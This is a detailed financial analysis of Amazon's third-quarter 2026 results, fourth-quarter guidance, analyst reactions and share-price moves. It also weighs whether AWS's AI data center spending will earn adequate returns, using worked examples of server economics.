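Jassy told analysts in October that Amazon could fund its investments and that AI would permanently change the scale of its revenue and free cash flow, according to 鲍. The first claim is well supported for the near term. Amazon held $123.0 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, enough to cover a quarterly outflow as large as the third quarter's for more than three quarters without new borrowing, though other investments would have shortened that time. It could also borrow, as the July and December sales showed.

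Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, Amazon could also raise cash by selling some of its Anthropic shares. The stake was worth perhaps $210 billion after the first day of trading, roughly five times the twelve-month outflow. But selling a large part of it would probably lower Anthropic's share price and would bring forward tax on the gains. The stake is also an unreliable reserve because it could lose value just when AWS's cash flow weakened.

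## Guidance, analysts' forecasts and the share price

Amazon reported a record operating margin for the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income beat both its own guidance and analysts' forecasts. Sales, earnings per share and advertising revenue were below analysts' forecasts, while capital spending was almost a third higher than forecast. The shares fell about 7% within an hour of the announcement, but by early December they were trading above their pre-announcement price. Differences, ratios and implied figures below are calculated from reported numbers.

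### The results against guidance and consensus

Guidance is a company's own forecast. With each set of results, Amazon publishes a range for the next quarter's net sales and operating income. Consensus is the average of forecasts by analysts at banks and research firms, compiled by data firms such as FactSet and S&P. Analysts see the guidance before they finalize their forecasts, which they can update until the day of the results.

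Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars unless marked otherwise. Where two figures appear for consensus, they come from different compilers.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amazon's July guidance | Consensus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | 197–202 | 202.2–202.3 | 201.9 |
| Operating income | 22.5–26.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| Earnings per share | None | $1.96–$1.97 | $1.89 |
| AWS growth | None | 38% | 39.3% |
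| Advertising growth | None | 18% | 12% |
| Capital spending, before sale proceeds and incentives | None for the quarter | 58.7 | 77.3 |

The consensus for operating income and capital spending comes from Wheatley's *Despite cloud boom, Amazon's stock falls on disappointing earnings and revenue miss* (2026). The forecasts for AWS and advertising come from MarketWatch's *Amazon's stock drops* (2026).

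Sales were less than 0.2% below the consensus, and StockStory's *Amazon (NASDAQ:AMZN) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026) did not count this as a miss. They fell short because analysts had expected sales slightly above the top of Amazon's own forecast range. Exchange rates helped somewhat, costing Amazon about $0.5 billion less than it had allowed for in July.

Advertising revenue was about $1.2 billion lower than the forecast growth of 18% would have produced, a gap several times the shortfall in total sales. Part of the error probably lay in the forecasts. Advertising had been growing 22%, and management estimated that Prime Day's move and other timing factors reduced growth by 8.5 points, so an analyst who allowed for all of that would have forecast 13% or 14%.

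The published consensus was for AWS revenue to grow 38%, but Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told clients that institutional investors had been expecting 40% or more, according to MarketWatch. AWS revenue was about $0.4 billion higher than 38% growth would have produced and about $0.2 billion lower than 40% growth would have.

### How operating income beat forecasts while earnings per share missed

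Earnings per share depend on net income, not operating income. Amazon had about 10.95 billion diluted shares, so a forecast of $1.96 a share implies net income of $21.5 billion, which is $4.7 billion less than the operating income analysts expected. The actual gap between operating income and net income was $7.4 billion.

The whole miss therefore came from the $2.7 billion difference between those gaps, not from the stores or AWS. The estimate is rough because the two forecasts may come from different groups of analysts. The $1.89 is the GAAP figure, which is calculated after deducting costs such as share-based pay, although Wheatley describes it as earnings before those costs.

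The same weakness in the measure made Amazon's results look better a year earlier. Analysts had expected $1.57 a share for the third quarter of 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Amazon earnings beat estimates on surging cloud growth*, and Amazon reported $1.95. Without the gain on Anthropic, the figure would have been about $1.30, well below the forecast, partly because of legal settlement and severance costs that quarter.

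### The fourth-quarter guidance

Amazon's guidance for October through December is in the table, in billions of dollars.

| | Low end | Midpoint | High end | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | 240 | 243.5 | 247 | 213.4 |
| Operating income | 28.5 | 31.0 | 33.5 | 25.0 |
| Operating margin | 11.9% | 12.7% | 13.6% | 11.7% |

The midpoint of the sales guidance is 0.3% below the $244.16 billion that analysts expected, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). Herrera reports that the range for operating income was also lower than analysts predicted, but does not give their figure.

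A margin of 12.7% would be more than a percentage point below the third quarter's record, mostly for seasonal reasons. Holiday shopping increases sales at the low-margin store businesses, so AWS makes up a smaller share of the total. If AWS grows 39% again, it will bring in about $49.6 billion, or 20% of sales at the midpoint, compared with 23% in the third quarter. If the margins of AWS and the stores didn't change, that shift would lower Amazon's margin to about 13.1%.

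The remaining 0.4 points equal about $1 billion of operating income. Management told analysts that fuel and long-distance freight would cost more in the fourth quarter than in the third, and that surcharges on third-party sellers would cover only part of the increase, according to *亚马逊财报会*, a Chinese account of the call (刘蕊, 2026). Depreciation on the equipment Amazon has been buying will also rise.

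The midpoint implies a margin one percentage point higher than a year earlier, but the underlying gain is smaller because the fourth quarter of 2025 included at least $0.6 billion of write-downs. Adding them back raises that quarter's margin to 12.0%, and adding back any severance charged in the quarter would raise it further.

If AWS brings in $49.6 billion, the midpoint of the sales guidance implies that the rest of Amazon's sales would grow about 9%, slightly slower than the 10% to 11% over the second and third quarters together. Amazon is hiring 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States, up from 250,000 in 2025, according to ABC News. The increase does not prove that management expects sales to be higher than its guidance, because faster delivery may need more staff per order.

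### How cautious Amazon's guidance has been

Amazon's recent forecasts of operating income have been too low. In April it forecast $20 billion to $24 billion for the second quarter (Amazon), and it earned $27.5 billion. Without $1.2 billion of one-off benefits, it would still have exceeded the top of the range by $2.3 billion. In the third quarter it exceeded the top of that quarter's range by $1.6 billion.

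Without legal settlement and restructuring charges, Amazon's operating income in the third quarter of 2025 would have been $1.2 billion above its guidance, according to VectorShift. The guidance assumes no new settlements or restructuring. Reported operating income was only $17.4 billion, which makes the quarter look like an exception.

Sales forecasts have been closer to actual sales. Sales were $0.4 billion above the top of the forecast range in the last quarter of 2025, $1.6 billion above it in the second quarter of 2026, and just below it in the third quarter of 2026.

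In the last two quarters, excluding one-off benefits, operating income exceeded the top of Amazon's range by $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion. If it exceeds the new range by as much, it will be between $35 billion and $36 billion. With sales at the midpoint, the margin would be 14.4% to 14.7%, another record. This estimate relies on only two quarters, and a large settlement or round of job cuts would make it wrong, but the pattern suggests that Amazon expects more than the $31 billion midpoint. Amazon will probably beat the range, and analysts appear to have allowed for this already, which would explain why their forecasts were above it.

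### What analysts made of the results

Thill, of Jefferies, called the quarter's results "mostly weak". Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the bank's trading desk, agreed that the fourth-quarter guidance was "light" but described the outlook for AWS as "a bright spot" (MarketWatch).

Favuzza meant Jassy's forecast that AWS would grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He noted that large cloud companies almost never give an outlook for several years ahead, and that sales of Trainium chips outside AWS could push growth above 40%. The two readings are compatible, because Thill was judging the quarter and Favuzza was mainly judging a forecast that nobody can test until 2027.

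Emily Collins, a research director at Forrester, was less sure about advertising. She wrote that it "remains an open question" how far general-purpose AI agents will change where shoppers discover products and where advertisements can influence them. Jassy said on the call that few customers shop through such agents yet, because it is neither pleasant nor convenient. He has an interest in saying so, and his statement covers only the present. Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, had more than 400 million users over the past year, so the company evidently expects many people to shop with AI in some form.

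The disappointing quarter did little to change analysts' longer-term views. The consensus forecast for 2027 earnings was about $10.56 a share on the day of the results (Richmond, 2026, *Live*) and $10.66 a month later, when 59 analysts recommended buying the shares, two recommended holding them and none recommended selling (Jadeja, 2026, *Amazon Is Bouncing on Black Friday After a Rough Week*). These near-unanimous ratings are of limited use to investors because brokerage analysts seldom tell clients to sell a large company.

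Jadeja's own target price of $317 deserves little weight. The accompanying chart starts from a base price of $208 and applies adjustments of +2%, −1% and +3%, which would give about $216. The chart also shows a twelve-month free cash outflow of $1.2 billion, a small fraction of the actual figure.

At a share price of $250.66, Amazon cost about 20 times its earnings over the past year, according to the article, compared with 27 times for Microsoft. That makes Amazon look cheaper than it is, because those earnings include the huge gains on Anthropic. At the same price, Amazon cost about 23.5 times the earnings analysts expect for 2027.

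### The share price

| Date | Amazon's share price | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October, close | $254.6 | |
| 29 October, close | $243.8 | −4% |
| 29 October, just after the results | $228.3 | −6% |
| 25 November, close | $244.4 | +7% |
| Early December, when Amazon priced its convertible notes | $262.5 | +7% |

Amazon's shares first fell on 29 October, before the company reported its results. Alphabet had published its results the previous evening, with weaker growth than analysts expected and a larger cash outflow, and its shares lost 12.6% on the 29th. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, fell only about 1% that day. Microsoft's shares barely moved and Meta's rose 2%, so investors were not selling every company that spends heavily on AI. They probably took Alphabet's results as a warning about Amazon, which also depends on both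 cloud computing and advertising.

The second fall was a response to Amazon's own news. Investors must have been reacting mainly to the written results, which contained the misses, the fourth-quarter guidance and the cash outflow. The shares fell even though those results also included the forecast of 40% growth for AWS. *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026) was already reporting a drop of more than 7% at 4:37 p.m. New York time, and ABC News still described the analysts' call as upcoming a quarter of an hour later. 刘蕊 reports that the fall deepened to 7.3% and links it to the announcement on the call that capital spending would rise again in 2027, but most of the fall came before the call.

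Wheatley and Jadeja (2026), in *Amazon Just Delivered a Record-Breaking Quarter*, both emphasize cash flow. That is plausible, given how far capital spending exceeded forecasts, but all the figures came out together, so their effects on the share price cannot be separated.

It is less clear how much of the fall lasted into regular trading on 30 October. Jadeja writes that a bad week in late November, when the shares lost about 6%, erased the month's gains. If this is literally true, the shares ended October at about $244 or higher and so recovered nearly all of the after-hours loss within a day, but Jadeja may have been writing loosely. The first reaction to results can also reverse. Amazon's shares rose 4.6% the day after its second-quarter results and then fell 6.1% over the following 30 days, according to Richmond.

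AI and technology shares fell broadly in November. The Nasdaq-100 lost about 9.5% between 29 October and 5 November and was still about 7% down at the start of December. Over roughly the same period, Amazon's shares rose 8% from their price just before the results. The results therefore did no lasting damage visible in the share price, and the wider sell-off cannot have been the main influence on it.

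Anthropic's stock market listing may have helped Amazon's shares recover. The 45% rise from the offer price by 4 December is worth roughly $80 billion before tax to a holder of 12% of Anthropic, or about $7 for each Amazon share. Amazon's shares gained $18 between 25 November and the pricing of the convertible notes, so Anthropic could account for part of the recovery but probably not most of it.

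## The argument over whether the spending will pay

Andy Jassy says that Amazon's $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and the larger sum planned for 2027, will earn strong returns. His figures support this if customers keep renting the servers at close to today's prices for about five years. The main dispute is over whether they will, because AWS has built its AI business during a shortage and nobody has seen what its equipment earns without one. In October, according to D'Innocenzio, worries about the data center boom were weighing on the whole AI industry. Estimates, growth rates and examples below are calculated from reported figures unless a source is named.

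Jassy's case, as he made it on the July and October calls, has five premises:

1. Customers will rent new capacity as fast as AWS can build it.
2. AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.
3. AI services will earn margins close to those of core services.
4. Data centers and servers will earn money for long enough to repay their cost.
5. Amazon can fund the years between spending the money and earning it back.

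### Whether customers will use the capacity and pay for it

Demand currently exceeds supply, and AWS has already sold most of its 2027 capacity. In response to fears of overbuilding, Jassy says Amazon can still hold back on servers, which it buys only a few months ahead. "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital," he said in July, according to Statementdog.

This limits the risk, since servers and networking equipment probably make up between half and two-thirds of the spending. It doesn't protect the money spent on buildings, or on servers that are already running when demand weakens. For those, Jassy responds that customers are taking most AI capacity on contracts of at least five years. But a contract helps only if the customer can pay, and about 40% of the backlog comes from two AI labs that still need investors' money.

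Jassy expects the largest demand to come eventually from ordinary companies. On the Andreessen Horowitz podcast in October, he predicted that nearly all existing business applications would use inference heavily within five to seven years. According to 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* (2026), he also said inference was still "an order of magnitude too expensive", which discourages companies from rewriting software that already works.

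The demand forecast therefore depends on a price cut of roughly 90%. If the price of a token falls that far, customers will have to use ten times as many tokens to keep AWS's inference revenue the same, and 50 times as many to multiply it by five. Growth on this scale is conceivable, given that Bedrock's token volume rose nearly 17-fold in a year.

Cheaper tokens don't necessarily reduce a new server's revenue. If it produces ten times as many tokens as its predecessor and each sells for a tenth of the price, its revenue is the same. But the older server still produces the old number of tokens and must sell them at the lower price. Falling prices would therefore support Jassy's first premise but weaken his fourth.

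He also points to the speed of growth so far. AWS had a run rate of about $60 million after its first three years, while its AI business passed $25 billion in the same time, 华尔街见闻 reports. The comparison favors the AI business, which started inside an established company with many customers and has sold to labs that raised tens of billions of dollars from investors. AWS had to persuade its first customers that renting computers made sense.

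### Growth above 40% in 2027 and 2028

In Amazon's results release, Jassy projected AWS growth of "over 40% both in 2027 and in 2028". The table shows, in billions of dollars, what growth of exactly 40% a year would mean, assuming AWS grows 39% again in the last quarter of 2026.

| | AWS sales | Increase over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 129 | |
| 2026, estimated | 175 | 47 |
| 2027 at 40% | 246 | 70 |
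| 2028 at 40% | 344 | 98 |

To meet the forecast, AWS would have to grow about 8.8% a quarter until the end of 2028. It grew 8.9% in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have to roughly keep up its present pace for more than two years. As AWS gets larger, the same percentage growth requires more dollars. The quarterly increase would have to rise from $3.8 billion to almost $8 billion by late 2028, and the largest so far is $4.6 billion.

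The forecast for 2027 is consistent with Amazon's plan to double its power capacity by the end of that year. There is less evidence for 2028. When an analyst asked in July about capacity for 2028 and beyond, Jassy gave no figure.

Delays in power connections or construction would quickly push sales below the forecast. Suppose AWS is growing 8.8% a quarter, and a delay stops all growth in the first quarter of 2027 before it resumes at the same rate. Sales for 2027 would be about $226 billion instead of $246 billion, and growth for the year would be 29% instead of 40%. A delay at a few sites would do much less harm, and AWS would still get the revenue later. Management warned in October that capacity additions naturally vary from quarter to quarter, according to 刘蕊.

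Amazon has not said whether the 40% includes sales of Trainium chips outside AWS, which it plans to start in late 2027. Such sales normally count in full as revenue on delivery, so $10 billion of them in 2028 would add about four percentage points to that year's growth. Two years of 41% growth would be weaker evidence of demand for AWS's data centers if the growth included chip sales.

### What a trillion dollars would take

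In July Jassy said AWS could reach $1 trillion of annual revenue "in time". By October he had given a timeframe of five to ten years. *Andy Jassy's prediction* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Jassy said the stores could also reach $1 trillion in that period, and that no business has ever reached that figure.

The two ends of the range require very different growth from AWS. Sales must reach 5.4 times the $184 billion run rate, which takes growth of about 40% a year for five years or about 18% a year for ten. If AWS grows 40% in each of the first two years, it must keep up that rate for three more years to meet the early date, but needs only about 14% a year over the following eight years to meet the late one.

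The five-year version is hard to believe because of the amounts involved. In the fifth year AWS would have to add about $290 billion of revenue, more than one and a half times its present run rate. To reach $1 trillion, it would also need $2.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion of capital spending, or at least $420 billion a year for five years, if each additional dollar of annual revenue takes as much spending as in 2026. That ratio is about $2.50 to $2.90 per dollar, because AWS will probably account for 65% to 73% of Amazon's $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and its run rate should rise by about $56 billion between the last quarter of 2025 and the last quarter of 2026.

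Over ten years the cost would be $210 billion to $230 billion a year, plus the cost of replacing worn-out servers. The ratio is rough and may be too high, because some of the 2026 spending is for buildings that will open later and memory is unusually expensive. Even so, the ten-year version looks possible for a company of Amazon's size, while the five-year version would require it to spend several times as much on AWS as it does now.

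Jassy gives four reasons for the forecast, according to 刘蕊's summary: customers have signed large contracts in advance, companies are at an early stage of using inference, cheaper inference will increase demand, and new uses such as security and AI agents keep appearing. The signed contracts cover only part of the forecast, since the entire $578 billion backlog equals about seven months of sales at $1 trillion a year.

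The target is easier for Amazon's two retail segments, which had about $636 billion of sales, including advertising, in the twelve months through September. They would reach $1 trillion in ten years by growing a little under 5% a year, or in five years by growing 9% to 10% a year, which is close to their current rate.

### Margins on AI services

In July Jassy described AI margins as "a little ahead" of where core margins had been at the same point in their development. In October, according to Millward, they were "well ahead" and "rapidly improving". Amazon did not publish an AI margin either time or define the point of comparison.

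The definition matters a great deal. If it means three years after launch, the comparison is with AWS around 2009, when the business was tiny and Amazon did not publish its profit. If it means a similar amount of revenue, the comparison is with 2018, when AWS had sales of $25.7 billion and an operating margin of 28%. A margin well above 28% would be impressive, but one well above a start-up's might mean very little.

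AI services can earn higher margins than core cloud services once did and still earn less than those services do now. According to 刘蕊's summary of the October call, management's position is that AI has lower margins than traditional cloud services, and that this and component prices will put pressure on AWS.

Optimists can point to AWS's overall margin. In its coverage of the July results, The Information called it an accomplishment that AWS had raised that margin to 39.4% while depreciation on new chips and servers was rising. Part of the gain was unrelated to operations. Chief financial officer Brian Olsavsky told analysts that a change in the value of energy contracts had added about $600 million, mostly at AWS. Without it, the margin would have been about 38.1%, still 5.2 points higher than a year earlier. Compared with that adjusted figure, the third quarter's margin of nearly 39% looks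 like a small improvement instead of a decline.

But AI supplied only about 15% of AWS's sales in the second quarter, so the overall margin is weak evidence of AI's margin. The table shows three AI margins that would each have produced the overall 38.1%, and what would happen to that figure if AI grew to half of AWS's sales while the margins on AI and on the rest of AWS stayed the same.

| Assumed AI margin | Core margin this implies | AWS margin if AI were half of sales |
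|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 27% |
| 25% | 40% | 33% |
| 35% | 39% | 37% |

AWS's current profitability therefore doesn't show whether its AI business is healthy or poor. If AI keeps growing faster than core services, the segment's results should show which it is within a few years.

In July Jassy said that Amazon breaks even on servers and networking equipment in a little less than three years on average. A $100 server that broke even in exactly three years would bring in about $33 a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. Depreciating it over five years would take $20 of this, leaving about $13 of operating income. The operating margin would be 40% if running costs were zero, or 30% if they took a quarter of revenue. Depreciating the server over six years would raise that 30% to 37.5%. A three-year break-even is therefore consistent with AI margins somewhat below AWS's average,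 at least on equipment that Amazon depreciates over five years.

### Savings from Amazon's own chips

According to Belcourt's summary of the April 2026 call, management expects Trainium, which Amazon designs itself, to save the company tens of billions of dollars of capital spending a year at full scale. Management also expects an operating margin on inference several hundred basis points higher than with other companies' chips.

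Amazon plausibly saves money by using its own Trainium chips, since a company that buys accelerators from Nvidia also pays for Nvidia's profit. 刘蕊 reports that Bedrock runs mainly on Trainium. The size of the saving depends on the price Amazon assumes it would otherwise pay, which it has not published. A large buyer could probably negotiate a discount, which would reduce the saving.

The margin benefit is still small in dollars. If "several hundred" basis points means 500, and the benefit applied to all of the $25 billion AI run rate, it would be worth $1.25 billion a year, less than 2% of AWS's operating income at the third-quarter pace. On $200 billion of AI revenue, it would be worth $10 billion. The $2 billion that the chips saved in the third quarter is separate, because customers kept it.

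Supply also limits the advantage. Amazon gets a fixed allocation of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, so each Trainium chip it sells to an outside data center is one that AWS cannot rent out. Management told analysts that outside sales bring in cash sooner, while a chip in AWS's own servers generates cash for years. Amazon plans to adjust the split every year.

### The 35-point penalty for renting

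Jassy says renting from neoclouds lowers operating margin by about 35 percentage points. A reduction that large would have left AWS with an operating profit of about 4 cents on each dollar of third-quarter sales, instead of the roughly 39 cents it earned.

A penalty of that size is possible during a shortage. Suppose 50 of the 61 cents that AWS spends to earn a dollar go on servers, buildings and power, and the rest on staff and software. For the margin to fall by 35 points, the neocloud would have to charge 85 cents for the same capacity, 70% more than it costs AWS. Neoclouds can charge such prices when customers can't get capacity elsewhere. Once capacity is plentiful, they would have to charge less, and the penalty would shrink.

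The comparison also applies only to the rented part of a provider's capacity. A rival that got a fifth of its capacity by renting would lose about seven points of margin overall. Operating margin also leaves out the capital invested. AWS earns its 39 cents on equipment and buildings that cost perhaps $2.50 to $2.90, while a provider that rents from a neocloud invests very little of its own money to earn its 4 cents.

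### How long a server keeps earning

Amazon depreciates its servers over five or six years, and Jassy says they stay useful for at least that long. But Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that large cloud companies were overstating their profits. He said they spread the cost of AI chips over too many years, given a product cycle of two to three years.

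However, an old server is still worth running after a new product arrives, as long as customers pay more for it than it costs to run. If it earns $36 a year and costs $11 in electricity, staff and other expenses, the price customers pay can fall by almost 70% before its owner would do better to switch it off.

So far, demand for Amazon's older chips supports Jassy. The price of short-term rentals of the previous Trainium generation rose during the year, and the backlog for the previous Graviton generation doubled in a quarter after Amazon released Graviton5, according to 鲍. But Amazon has moved partway toward Burry's position by cutting the accounting life of some servers from six years to five.

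All of this evidence comes from a period when customers took whatever they could get, so it does not show how much a four-year-old accelerator will earn when new ones are easy to rent. A shortage of electricity does not always favor old chips, either. If a newer server could earn twice as much from the same power supply, AWS would make more money by replacing the old one early, even if customers were still willing to rent it.

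Jassy said in October that the returns on Amazon's strategy did not depend on scarce capacity. His best argument is that AWS offers more than accelerators. Customers who keep their data and applications there have reasons to stay when capacity is plentiful, unlike customers who only rent chips from a provider. That seems right for core services but is less convincing for the largest AI labs, which already spread their work across several clouds and can compare prices.

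An end to the shortage would affect AWS's revenue in stages. Servers that customers rent by the hour would lose value first. Those on five-year contracts would keep their price until the contracts expire, in 2031 or later for capacity that opened in 2026. By then Amazon would have recovered the cost of the servers, if its break-even estimate is right and the customers have paid. Equipment that Amazon buys late in the boom is at greater risk.

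Jassy expects a data center building to last more than 30 years and house five or six generations of servers, without Amazon having to spend the start-up capital again. But Amazon depreciates the heavy equipment in its data centers and warehouses over only 10 to 13 years, so a building that lasts 30 years will need much of that equipment replaced at least twice.

### Paying for the years in between

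Amazon's cash, borrowing capacity and investments make the fifth premise the safest for the next year or two. When an analyst asked in July where the money would come from, Olsavsky said only that the company had many options. Jassy said that free cash flow would suffer until revenue grew faster than capital spending, "which will happen at some point", but gave no date.

The gap could widen first. Operating cash flow should be about $179 billion in 2026. If it grew 29% again in 2027 and capital spending rose to $300 billion, free cash flow would be about minus $70 billion. Amazon could finance that too, but its ability to do so depends partly on the other premises. If AI demand weakened, operating cash flow and the value of the Anthropic stake would fall together, and lenders would charge more interest just when Amazon most needed to borrow.

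### What $100 of data center spending returns

A simplified example shows how much each assumption matters. Suppose Amazon spends $100, with $65 going to servers and networking equipment that last five years and $35 to a building and its power supply, which last 30. Customers pay $36 a year, in line with the ratio of spending to new revenue estimated above. Running costs are $11 a year, leaving $25 in cash.

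Depreciation is about $14 a year, which leaves operating income of $11 and a margin of 30%. At $25 a year, Amazon recovers the cost of the servers alone in 2.6 years, close to Jassy's figure, but recovering the whole $100 takes four years. Over five years Amazon collects $125 and still has a building with 25 years of use left.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The annual return is the interest rate Amazon would have to earn on the same money to end up equally well off. This calculation counts the building at its remaining accounting value and ignores tax.

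| | Cash collected before the servers wear out | Years to recover $100 | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $125 | 4.0 | 14% |
| Margin of 40% | $143 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Margin of 20% | $107 | 4.7 | 10% |
| Margin of 10% | $89 | Over 5 | 5% |
| Servers last six years | $150 | 4.0 | 17% |
| Servers last four years | $100 | 4.0 | 10% |
| Servers last three years | $75 | Over 3 | 3% |
| Revenue starts one year late | $125 | 5.0 | 11% |
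| Revenue starts two years late | $125 | 6.0 | 9% |
| Rental price falls 10% a year | $92 | Over 5 | 6% |
| Customer fails after two years, and new ones pay half | $71 | Over 5 | 0% |

The return depends most on how long the servers earn their original rent. Losing one year of server life reduces the return about as much as losing ten points of margin, and losing two years wipes out most of it. A steady fall in rental prices has a similar effect, because the servers bring in much less than planned in their later years. Amazon borrows at roughly 4% to 5%, so in the worst cases the investment would not cover the interest.

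A delay lowers the return the least, and the table overstates its effect by assuming that all of the money sits idle. If the building alone sat idle for a year and Amazon bought the servers when the power arrived, the return would be 13%. But if Amazon bought the servers too early, and they spent a year in storage and then earned money for only four years, the return would fall to 7%.

Jassy's argument about later generations also holds in this example. A second set of servers in the same building would cost $65 and, at the same rent, pay for itself in 2.6 years. Amazon would have to replace some power and cooling equipment and find customers for the second set in the early 2030s, after the present contracts have expired.

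Outsiders cannot replace these assumptions with real numbers because Amazon does not publish the operating margin of its AI services, the rent it receives per server or per gigawatt, the share of its capacity in use, or the age at which it retires accelerators. It has not explained whether its three-year break-even includes the cost of the building, or what share of engineering and sales expenses it deducts. If the break-even covers only the servers, as in the example, a payback of "a little less than three years" means about four years or more on the whole investment.
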